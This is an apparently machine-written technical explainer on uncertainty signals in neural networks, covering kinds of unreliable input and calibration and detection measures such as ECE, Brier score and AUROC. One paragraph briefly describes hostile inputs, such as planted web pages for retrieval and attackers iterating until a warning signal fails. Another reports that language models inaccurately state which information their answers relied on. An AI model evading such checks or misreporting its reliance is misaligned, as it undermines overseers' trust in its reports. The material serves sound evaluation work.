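# Uncertainty signals in neural networks for detecting unreliable inputs

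## What makes an input unreliable, and what a signal should show

A neural network uses learned calculations to turn an input, such as an image, a heart trace or a page of text, into an answer. It returns an answer for any input of the right format, even a noisy, unfamiliar or false one, and often gives it a high probability. An uncertainty signal is a number that engineers read from the network to catch such cases, so that a person can check the answer or the system can withhold it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system that refers an uncertain case to a medical expert.

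Suppose a network estimates whether a patient has an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin) and laboratory values. One ECG electrode has come loose, so part of the trace is noise, but the X-ray and laboratory values are sound. The network still produces a probability, and the doctor has to decide how much to trust it. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built a network of this type and tested it on 1,918 hospital cases. Their results provide figures for parts of this example, although they added artificial noise to the whole ECG, which only roughly imitates a loose electrode.

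### Four kinds of unreliable input

Here, an input is unreliable if an answer that relies on it is less likely to be right. The noisy ECG is *degraded*, meaning that it records the right thing but some of the information has been destroyed. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes such noise as an established cause of error for both clinicians and automated readers. A degraded input is harder to handle than a missing one, because software can leave out a missing ECG but will keep using a noisy one until something identifies it as noisy.

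An *unfamiliar* input may be a perfect recording of something the training data did not cover. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Some shifts leave the correct label unchanged, as when X-rays come from a different machine, and the network may still be right. Others introduce inputs that fit none of the network's labels, such as a picture of an airplane given to a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog".

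A *false* input can be both clean and familiar. If a patient's file contains another patient's laboratory results, every value may look normal even though the file is wrong. For language models, the usual example is a retrieved document that states an error in fluent prose. The document's format doesn't reveal the error, so a detector of noise or novelty has little evidence of it.

Finally, an input is *hostile* if somebody made it to steer the network's answer. An attacker may alter the pixels of an X-ray by amounts too small for a radiologist to notice, or plant a web page where a language model will retrieve it. The attacker can also try one version after another until both the network and its warning signal fail, so a detection rate measured on accidental faults may not hold for hostile inputs.

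These categories overlap. For example, severe noise is also unfamiliar to a network trained without it, as in the tests by Palo and colleagues.

### Three questions behind one score

Engineers often expect a single "uncertainty score" to show three separate things: whether the answer is likely to be wrong, whether the input is abnormal, and whether the answer depends on the abnormal input, meaning that it would change if someone replaced or removed that input. In the heart example, some of these can be true while others are false, in several combinations.

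| Situation | Answer wrong? | ECG abnormal? | Answer depends on the ECG? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose electrode, but the X-ray shows a plainly enlarged heart | No | Yes | No |
| Loose electrode, borderline X-ray, and the noise tips the result the wrong way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loose electrode, borderline X-ray, and the noise happens to tip it the right way | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loose electrode, but the X-ray alone already gives the wrong answer | Yes | Yes | No |
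| Sound ECG, and an ambiguous X-ray gives the wrong answer | Yes | No | No |

An alarm for abnormal ECGs would interrupt the doctor needlessly in the first situation and stay silent in the last. It would go off before a wrong answer in the fourth, but reattaching the electrode would not correct the error.

Measurements also show that a network can perform as well on highly abnormal inputs as on normal ones. When Palo and colleagues replaced every laboratory value with a random number, the network's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random patient with an enlarged heart above a random patient without one, where 0.5 is guessing) went from 0.758 to 0.769. Severe ECG noise lowered the AUROC to 0.745, but removing the ECG altogether lowered it further, to 0.728. The noisy trace apparently still carried some useful information, though the gap of 0.017 is only a little larger than the spread between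 training runs under severe noise (a standard deviation of 0.014 over five runs). These figures are averages over many patients. Changes in individual answers may have cancelled out, so a stable AUROC does not establish that any one patient's answer was independent of the bad input.

Electrode problems can also affect different systems very differently. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* describes a detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, whose AUROC stayed above 0.97 when the researchers blanked out randomly chosen ECG leads. The detector had been trained with missing channels, which may help explain the result, but the researchers did not test that factor on its own. In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, by contrast, moving the chest electrodes up or down often shifted an AI system's estimate of atrial fibrillation risk by two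 or three levels. That study was small, but the fault it describes is easy to overlook because a misplaced electrode can produce a trace with no visible noise.

Researchers have also confused wrong answers with abnormal inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many methods for spotting foreign inputs measure uncertainty about which label to choose. An ordinary photograph of two objects causes this uncertainty even though it comes from the same collection as the training images. In their tests, methods based on label uncertainty separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

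Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods known to detect foreign inputs better, or to be better calibrated (their probabilities agree more closely with observed frequencies), did not necessarily detect more wrong answers on familiar images. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifier in two ways. The version that was better at rejecting handwritten digits, which belonged to none of its classes, was worse at giving its own mistakes low confidence. They therefore recommend using one score to reject foreign inputs and another, with its own threshold, to decide whether to trust the labels on the rest. In their experiments, using two scores instead of one helped a lot when the foreign images were very different from the training images,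 but only marginally when they were similar.

Two scores of this kind still don't measure dependence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Did the Model Use That?* by removing information and observing the effect. They give a language model a question together with, for example, a passage that argues for a particular answer, then ask the question four more times without the passage. If the model first gave the passage's answer but repeats it at most once in the four repeats, they count the passage as influential. If the model repeats it three or four times, the passage only agreed with what the model would have answered anyway. They leave cases with two repeats out of four unscored. The test ignores correctness, so a true passage can be influential and a false one harmless. This definition is slightly narrower than dependence, because a passage counts as non-influential if it leads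 the model to an answer that is neither the passage's nor the model's usual one, even though removing the passage would change the output.

Removing a source may not reveal its influence when other sources repeat it. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method for scoring the sentences of a supplied text by the effect of leaving them out. It notes that if many sentences contain the same information, the response may change only when all of them are removed. A sentence that supports a statement can also score low if the model had already learned the fact in training. A source can therefore support an answer that does not depend on it, so a list of supporting sources does not establish which one produced the answer.

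### What happens inside the network

A classifier's last step before the answer yields one number for each possible answer, called a logit. Logits can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of answer k and the sum runs over all the possible answers. Most people who speak of a network's confidence mean the largest of these probabilities.

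Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier produces the logits 4 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The logits −6 and −10 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. If low logits overall were a hint that the picture shows neither animal, the softmax would erase it. Rudner and Toner illustrate the problem with a system that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. The probabilities for the ten digits have to sum to one, and there is no "none of the above" option. Adding one is difficult, since developers rarely have training data for everything else that might turn up.

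Between the input and the logits, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers usually call an image classifier's last hidden state before the logits its features. Training shapes the features almost entirely for the task. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that a network that only has to tell trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. The network computes the logits from the features, so any information missing from the features is also missing from the logits.

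Language models and many image networks also use attention. To update the hidden state of one element, such as a word, the network takes a weighted average of information from other elements. Each attention weight is one element's share of that average. A large weight shows where a step in the calculation got its information, but not whether the answer would change without that information. *Tokengeist* (2026), a paper on tracing the sources of a language model's output, makes this distinction explicitly. A high score in a removal test means that the output becomes less probable without the source, regardless of the attention weights.

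### Uncertainty from noise and from lack of knowledge

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements. In medicine, He and colleagues count noisy devices and radiologists' disagreements over the edge of a tumour as sources of aleatoric uncertainty, and patients whom the training set represents poorly as a source of epistemic uncertainty. On the usual account, more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

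A common way to calculate the two parts uses several trained versions of a network, or a probability distribution over its parameters. The measure is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all the answers are equally probable:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between them.

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement (formally, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters) represents epistemic uncertainty. If two versions of the heart network both give a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but about 0.92 of that bit is disagreement. A single network's output of 0.5 does not distinguish these two cases.

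The uncertainty caused by the loose electrode is hard to classify as purely aleatoric or epistemic. The noise is aleatoric by the usual definition, since data from more patients would not restore the signal lost in this recording. But if the training data contained no loose electrodes, the network also lacks knowledge, and examples of the fault could improve its answers. A technician can also remove the noise by reattaching the electrode. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

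*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) raises a more serious objection. It argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. For example, the average entropy in the formula only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data, and the estimate can be poor. The paper also stresses that a model's uncertainty follows from its own probabilities, which may not match reality. If a false document leads every version of a language model to give the same wrong answer, both parts of the formula shrink as the error appears.

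Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. With unlimited training data on cats and dogs, uncertainty about the network's parameters would disappear, but airplanes would still be unfamiliar to it. Li, Lu and colleagues observed this effect on a small scale. As they added training data to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, its epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

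### Where to look for a signal

A signal is inspectable if someone can read it while the network is in use, without knowing the correct answer. The easiest place to read one is the output, which means the softmax probabilities in a classifier and the probability of each generated token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), token probabilities vary with the length of the answer, mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, and cannot by themselves separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but they split the probability between them.

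Designers can also build a reliability estimate into the network. The heart network by Palo and colleagues computes a reliability weight for each source, which sets how strongly that source counts in the combined prediction. When random numbers replaced the laboratory values, the average weight for that source fell from 0.366 to 0.107, as it should. The ECG weight fell from 0.447 to 0.357 under moderate noise but rose to 0.513 under severe noise, where the network performed worse. These weights come from a single trained copy of the network, but they show that a reliability weight can rise when its input becomes less reliable.

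Signals can also come from hidden states and attention weights. These contain far more numbers than the output does, and reading them usually requires a second tool, such as a probe, which is a small classifier that learns to recognise a property from hidden states. The removal test does not belong on this list because it requires running the network again on a changed input, but it can be the standard for judging any signal meant to show dependence.

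A language model's own words can also serve as a signal of uncertainty. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between asking the model for a number and inferring its confidence from hedges such as "probably". Zhou and colleagues instead asked eleven frontier models which information their answers relied on, and checked the replies against their removal test. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion from the user in at most 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent, but it also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

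## How to score an uncertainty signal

Engineers score a signal on test cases whose correct answers they know. They run the network on each case, record the signal, and compare it with what it is meant to indicate. The simplest test compares the network's confidence with whether its answer was right. A confidence signal should be well calibrated, and it should also discriminate, which means giving right answers higher values than wrong ones, but it can have either property without the other.

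### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. No finite test set can confirm this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers share the same one. Engineers therefore group answers of similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated network and below it for an overconfident one. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the idea to tables that weather forecasters compiled around 1920.

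As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a reader can't tell whether a large gap comes from three answers or three thousand. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, adds two histograms under the diagram, one showing the confidence of right answers and the other that of wrong answers. If the two histograms coincide, the signal doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if the curve is close to the diagonal.

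The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b, acc(b) is their accuracy and conf(b) their average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. A related measure, the maximum calibration error, takes the largest gap instead of the average.

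The absolute value in the ECE formula removes the direction of the gap. An ECE of 0.1 can come from overconfidence or underconfidence, and overconfidence is usually more dangerous with unreliable inputs. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a family of indices, including separate ones for overconfidence and underconfidence. A simpler remedy is to report average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign.

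### How the bins affect the result

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) calls 15 equal-width bins the most popular choice at the time. The number of bins can change the ECE considerably. Suppose a network gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.82 and gets 46 of them right (92%), and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.88 and gets 39 right (78%). With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.10. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that an apparent improvement in ECE may come from overconfidence and underconfidence canceling out within a bin.

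Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but hold fewer answers, so chance creates larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to ten answers, and each has exactly a 0.9 probability of being right, the average gap in that bin is still about 0.07. With 1,000 answers it is about 0.008. A small test set of corrupted inputs can therefore have a higher ECE than a large clean set even if the network is equally well calibrated on both.

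Most of a confident network's answers fall in the top one or two bins, according to Nixon and colleagues, so the ECE depends almost entirely on those bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that bins that each hold the same number of answers give a less biased estimate.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a method that replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed in its bin. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it cut the ECE by 78 percent, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class, it fell by only 19 percent. *Calibrate* (2022) shows a reliability diagram for a breast cancer dataset that changes greatly between eight bins and ten. But *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed the ECE with 20,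 30, 40 and 50 bins, and the values changed little for most methods and the ranking stayed the same. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image, so these bins probably held far more predictions than the bins of an ordinary medical test set would. The number of bins is therefore a bigger concern for small test sets, which are common when the unreliable inputs have to be collected or created.

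### Smooth ECE and other replacements

Even with unlimited data, ECE can jump when the confidence barely changes. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) analyses an example, restated here in terms of right and wrong answers. A network gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, and half the answers are right, so the ECE is zero. If the confidence then changes to 0.51 for the right answers and 0.49 for the wrong ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.49 in both groups, and the ECE rises to 0.49. Yet the new signal is far more useful, because it identifies every error. Its binned ECE is 0.49 with ten bins, which have a boundary at 0.5, but zero with fifteen, which put all the answers in the same bin.

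Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a weighted average. For each answer i they take the residual y_i − f_i, where f_i is the confidence and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At every point t between 0 and 1 they average the residuals, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to t, and then add up the absolute values:

smECE_σ = ∫ | (1/N) Σ_i K_σ(t, f_i) × (y_i − f_i) | dt.

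K_σ is a bell-shaped weight of width σ, folded back at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside that range. A wider bell gives a smaller result, so the result equals σ at exactly one width. That value is the smooth ECE, so nobody has to choose the width. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, the formula gives about 0.06 instead of 0.49. The distance to calibration is roughly how far the confidence values would have to move to become calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran also prove that the smooth ECE is at least half this distance and at most twice its square root.

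Smooth ECE also has limits. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that bins work well for a forecaster who uses only a few values, such as multiples of 10 percent. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that a predictor with an arbitrarily small smooth calibration error can still lead to much worse decisions than a simple relabelling of its outputs would. Swapping the values in the example, so that right answers get 0.49 and wrong answers 0.51, leaves the smooth ECE at about 0.06, but a user who accepts answers above 0.5 would then accept every wrong answer and no right ones.

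Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose another replacement, rankECE. They sort the answers by confidence, multiply each residual by the next, and average the products. The products average zero where the network is calibrated, but are positive on average where it is overconfident, because neighbouring residuals there tend to both be negative. The result estimates the squared calibration gap without bins, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared gap. They also restate a proof that no method can estimate the squared gap reliably for every network and dataset, however large the sample. rankECE is accurate unless the gap fluctuates rapidly as confidence changes, which they consider rare for ordinary classifiers.

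*V-ECE* (2026) first learns a function that corrects the confidence. For the usual absolute gap, the correction only has to identify whether the confidence is too high or too low.

There is also a case for keeping ordinary ECE. Chidambaram and colleagues compared it with a version that adds random noise to the logits, which removes the jumps. The two gave nearly identical results for standard image classifiers on three common datasets. The jumps may therefore be rare in trained networks, though they describe these experiments as initial. The bigger problem, which no replacement solves, is that a signal gets a perfect score if it gives every answer the average accuracy.

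### Brier score and log score

The Brier score and the log score use every answer individually, so they need no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (f_i − y_i)²

Log score = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln f_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − f_i)].

Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the network states q, the expected Brier score is

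0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the network outputs confidence q, the expected Brier score is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The second term is zero only at q = 0.7. The 0.21 remains whatever confidence the network outputs, because the outcome is uncertain. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log sum, and at a confidence of exactly 1 the log score becomes infinite.

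Over a whole test set, the Brier score splits in the same way into a calibration part and a remainder. The remainder is small when the signal sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so a better Brier score may reflect a smaller remainder rather than better calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends using the calibration part alone as a bin-free replacement for ECE. The calibration part is defined without bins, but it is the same squared gap that Chatterjee and Barber discuss, so estimating it from data still requires bins, smoothing or some other assumption.

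Two signals on a task with 70 percent accuracy show how much the measures can conflict. The AUROC here compares the model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones.

| Confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.98 for wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 1 |

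The constant signal of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The other signal finds every error, since a threshold of 0.985 separates right predictions from wrong ones, but anyone who reads 0.98 as a probability will be badly misled. The constant signal does better on both proper scores. However, only the other signal can be repaired, by changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0, because no recalculation can extract a ranking from a constant.

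### AUROC and false alarms

AUROC measures discrimination. For a signal s that should be higher for positive cases than for negative ones, it equals

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the values for a random positive and a random negative case. The positive cases can be right answers, abnormal inputs, or answers that depend on a particular input, so an AUROC means little until its author says which.

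AUROC depends only on the order of the values. Squaring every confidence value would make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, notes that a classifier can have a near-perfect AUROC and poor calibration. In a binary classifier, temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one constant) can greatly change the calibration without reordering the confidence values.

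AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, although a system in use has only one. For example, two detectors of bad inputs can both have an AUROC of 0.90 but rank inputs differently. Detector A gives 90 percent of bad inputs higher values than any good input, and the other 10 percent lower values than any good input. Detector B gives 10 percent of good inputs higher values than any bad input, and the other 90 percent lower values than any bad input. If a hospital wants to catch 95 percent of bad inputs, detector A must also flag every good input, while detector B flags only 10 percent of good inputs.

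The false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate measures this difference. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector catches a chosen share of bad inputs, often 95 percent, and then report the share of good inputs that also trigger it. This rate does not depend on how common bad inputs are, but the proportion of alarms that are real does. If 20 percent of good inputs trigger an alarm and 100 of 1,000 inputs are bad, the detector raises 95 true alarms and 180 false ones, so about one alarm in three is real. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. A report should therefore also give the proportion of bad inputs expected in use.

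### The risk-coverage curve

A doctor who can review only some of a network's answers may want to know how many errors remain among the rest. To find out, engineers sort the answers from most to least confident and keep the most confident share c, called the coverage. The risk is the error rate among the answers they keep:

risk(c) = wrong answers kept / all answers kept.

A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage c. On the task with 70 percent accuracy, the signal with 0.99 and 0.98 has zero risk up to 70 percent coverage. At 80 percent coverage, the system keeps 10 wrong answers for every 70 right ones, a risk of 12.5 percent. With the constant signal, the order is arbitrary, so the expected risk is 30 percent at every coverage.

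The curve depends on both the quality of the signal and the accuracy of the network. A network that is wrong in 4 percent of cases and has a useless signal will have a risk of about 4 percent at every point on the curve, which may be lower than the risk of a less accurate network with an excellent signal. To compare signals, engineers should therefore compute them on the same network's answers. Ranking all the errors last gives the best possible curve for those answers, which can serve as a reference.

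### 900 clean inputs and 100 corrupted ones

Suppose a test set contains 900 clean inputs and 100 corrupted ones. The network answers 855 of the clean inputs correctly (95%) and 45 of the corrupted ones (45%), and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9.

| Measure | All 1,000 | 900 clean | 100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
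| ECE | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Log score | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.31 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network is perfectly calibrated over the whole set only because two errors cancel. It is slightly underconfident on the clean inputs, where it gets 45 more answers right than its confidence implies, and 45 points overconfident on the corrupted ones, where it gets 45 fewer right. Its confidence also can't be used to detect the corrupted inputs, because it is the same for all 1,000 cases, so any threshold flags all of them or none.

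This cancellation is more serious than the kind inside a wide bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) observes that a bin can conceal opposite errors, and narrower bins can sometimes separate them. Here all the answers have exactly the same confidence, so no choice of bins can separate the errors, and smooth ECE doesn't help either. Gopalan and colleagues explain that calibration measures and loss functions normally use only pairs of predictions and outcomes, so they can be applied to images, text or numbers. For the same reason, these measures stay the same no matter which inputs were corrupted. To find the 45-point gap, engineers have to label the corrupted cases and score them separately.

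The ECE of zero also depends on the mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. If half the inputs were corrupted and the accuracy on each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall to 70 percent and the ECE would rise to 0.20. With no corrupted inputs, the ECE would be 0.05. A network calibrated on last year's mixture can become overconfident just because a sensor starts failing more often.

Now suppose the network gives 0.95 to the clean inputs and 0.45 to the corrupted ones. The overall ECE is still zero, so it does not reflect the improvement. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0675 and the log score from 0.33 to 0.25. The AUROC for right against wrong answers rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and dropping the 100 least confident answers lowers the risk from 10 to 5 percent. But the AUROC is still 0.5 within each group, because all the clean inputs share one confidence and all the corrupted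 inputs share another. The signal now detects corruption perfectly but still cannot identify which clean inputs the network got wrong, although the overall AUROC of 0.75 could easily suggest that it can.

### Which measures to report

The right measures depend on which question the signal should answer.

| Question | Cases to compare | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer likely to be wrong? | Right and wrong answers | Brier or log score, reliability diagram with ECE or smooth ECE, AUROC, risk-coverage curve |
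| Is the input abnormal? | Unreliable inputs and comparable clean ones | AUROC, false alarms at a fixed detection rate |
| Does the answer depend on the input? | Answers that change when someone removes or replaces the input, and answers that don't | AUROC, false alarms at a fixed detection rate |

Calibration matters for the first question because doctors and downstream software may treat the confidence as a probability. A score for abnormal inputs often isn't on a probability scale, and ECE makes sense only if the score is meant to be the probability that the input is abnormal. The same applies to a score for dependence.

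For the first question, an evaluation should report every measure separately for clean inputs and for each kind of unreliable input. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports ECE, Brier score and log score separately for the ordinary ImageNet test images and for corrupted and otherwise altered versions. Gardoș scores a detector of AI-generated political images separately on pictures from image generators that may also appear in the training data and on pictures from generators the training data excluded. Separate scores also matter because improving results on one group may worsen them on the other. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, treats calibration on familiar data and detection of unfamiliar data as conflicting objectives and reports a score for each.

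Scoring a signal for abnormality requires both normal and abnormal inputs, so the useful way to divide the results is by type of fault. An average over severe and mild noise can hide a detector's failure to catch any of the mild cases. For dependence, the test set should include abnormal inputs that did not affect the answer. Otherwise, a detector that only recognizes abnormal inputs could score well without measuring whether the answer depended on them.

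A score on the expected mixture of clean and unreliable inputs is still needed alongside separate scores, because a deployed system applies one threshold to both. Separate scores also have larger sampling errors. With 100 corrupted inputs, an observed accuracy of 45 percent has a standard error of about five points. That is small compared with a 45-point gap, but too large to show that one signal is two points better calibrated than another.

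## Reading confidence and unfamiliarity from outputs and features

Engineers can get an uncertainty signal from almost any trained classifier by doing arithmetic on its outputs. Other signals take more work or computation because they need a different training procedure, repeated runs of the network, or several networks. All these methods estimate whether the answer is likely to be wrong or the input is abnormal. They assess the input as a whole, so in the heart example they would not show whether the X-ray or the ECG caused the uncertainty.

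### The highest softmax probability

The signal that requires the least computation is the highest softmax probability, max_k p_k. The network has already computed it, so it only needs to be compared with a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues criticise this whole family of methods but still describe the score as highly competitive with more complicated ones.

Its scale is often wrong, because training keeps rewarding a network for raising its probabilities even after it gets nearly every training example right. Guo and colleagues recommended a correction called temperature scaling, which uses a single number T:

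p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Engineers train the network as usual, then choose the T that gives the best log score on labelled examples it has not trained on. They leave the rest of the network unchanged. With T = 2, the cat-and-dog classifier's logits of 4 and 0 give "cat" a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The top answer stays the same for every input, so accuracy does not change. For one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

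However, temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, so a clean image and a corrupted one that produce the same logits still get the same confidence. Engineers also normally choose T on clean examples, and the procedure doesn't detect later changes in the inputs.

### Training a network to reject inputs

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) made rejection part of the training itself in *SelectiveNet*. Their network has an extra output g between 0 and 1, where a high value means that the system should accept the answer. The designer picks a target coverage c, and training minimises

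Σ_i g_i ℓ_i / Σ_i g_i + λ × max(0, c − average g)²,

where ℓ_i is the loss on training example i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is the average loss on accepted answers, which training can lower by reducing g for difficult examples. Without the penalty, the network could reach a low loss by rejecting almost everything. A further output must answer every training example, so that the features remain useful for the rejected ones too.

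Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, instead estimates the probability that the input contains any information about the answer. The model is

p(y | x) = w(x) p₁(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) p₀(y).

A separate network computes the reliability score w(x). The main network supplies p₁, its prediction for cases where the label is predictable. The last term, p₀, is a fixed distribution over labels that does not depend on the input.

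The training data do not show which labels were predictable, so training alternates between two steps. It first calculates, for each example, the probability that the observed label came from the predictable part:

γ = w p₁ / (w p₁ + (1 − w) p₀).

Suppose w is 0.5 and p₀ gives the observed label a probability of 0.5. Then γ is 0.64 if the main network gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 0.17 if it gives 0.1. In the other step, the main network trains on all the examples, weighted by γ, the reliability network trains to match γ, and p₀ is recalculated. Examples whose observed labels get a low probability from the main network therefore have less influence on its training.

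Bi first tested the method on artificial data with known answers. The method estimated the random labels' proportions as 0.41 and 0.59, against true values of 0.4 and 0.6, and accuracy rose with the reliability score. The harder test used three features of JPMorgan's share price to predict the direction of the next 15-minute movement. The network was trained on data up to November 2024 and tested on later data up to May 2026. Its overall accuracy was 44 percent, the same as an ordinary network's, and it exceeded that figure only on cases with a reliability score of at least 0.9. Adding a largely redundant fourth feature barely changed overall accuracy but made the reliability score much less useful.

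Bi also lists theoretical limits. The features must be continuous, reliability must change smoothly across them, and nothing guarantees that training converges to the right split. A further problem for detecting unreliable inputs is that the score reflects where labels were unpredictable in the training data, so there is no reason to expect a low score on an input unlike anything in that data. Neither of Bi's experiments included deliberately corrupted or foreign inputs.

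### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers usually switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), dropout stays on and the same input is run through the network perhaps 20 times. Each run omits different hidden values and gives slightly different probabilities. Their average is the prediction, and the variation between runs is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Drawing several answers from a language model is similar, except that the randomness usually comes from the choice of words.

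A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting parameters. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced it in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. They explain that the networks' predictions form a distribution whose spread can be used to estimate uncertainty. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

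The entropy formula from the first section separates this spread from the uncertainty that the members share. For two possible answers, the entropy of a probability q in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

In the earlier example, two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to an enlarged heart. Each member's entropy is 0.08 bits, so disagreement accounts for 0.92 bits of the 1-bit total. The table adds other cases.

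| Two members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

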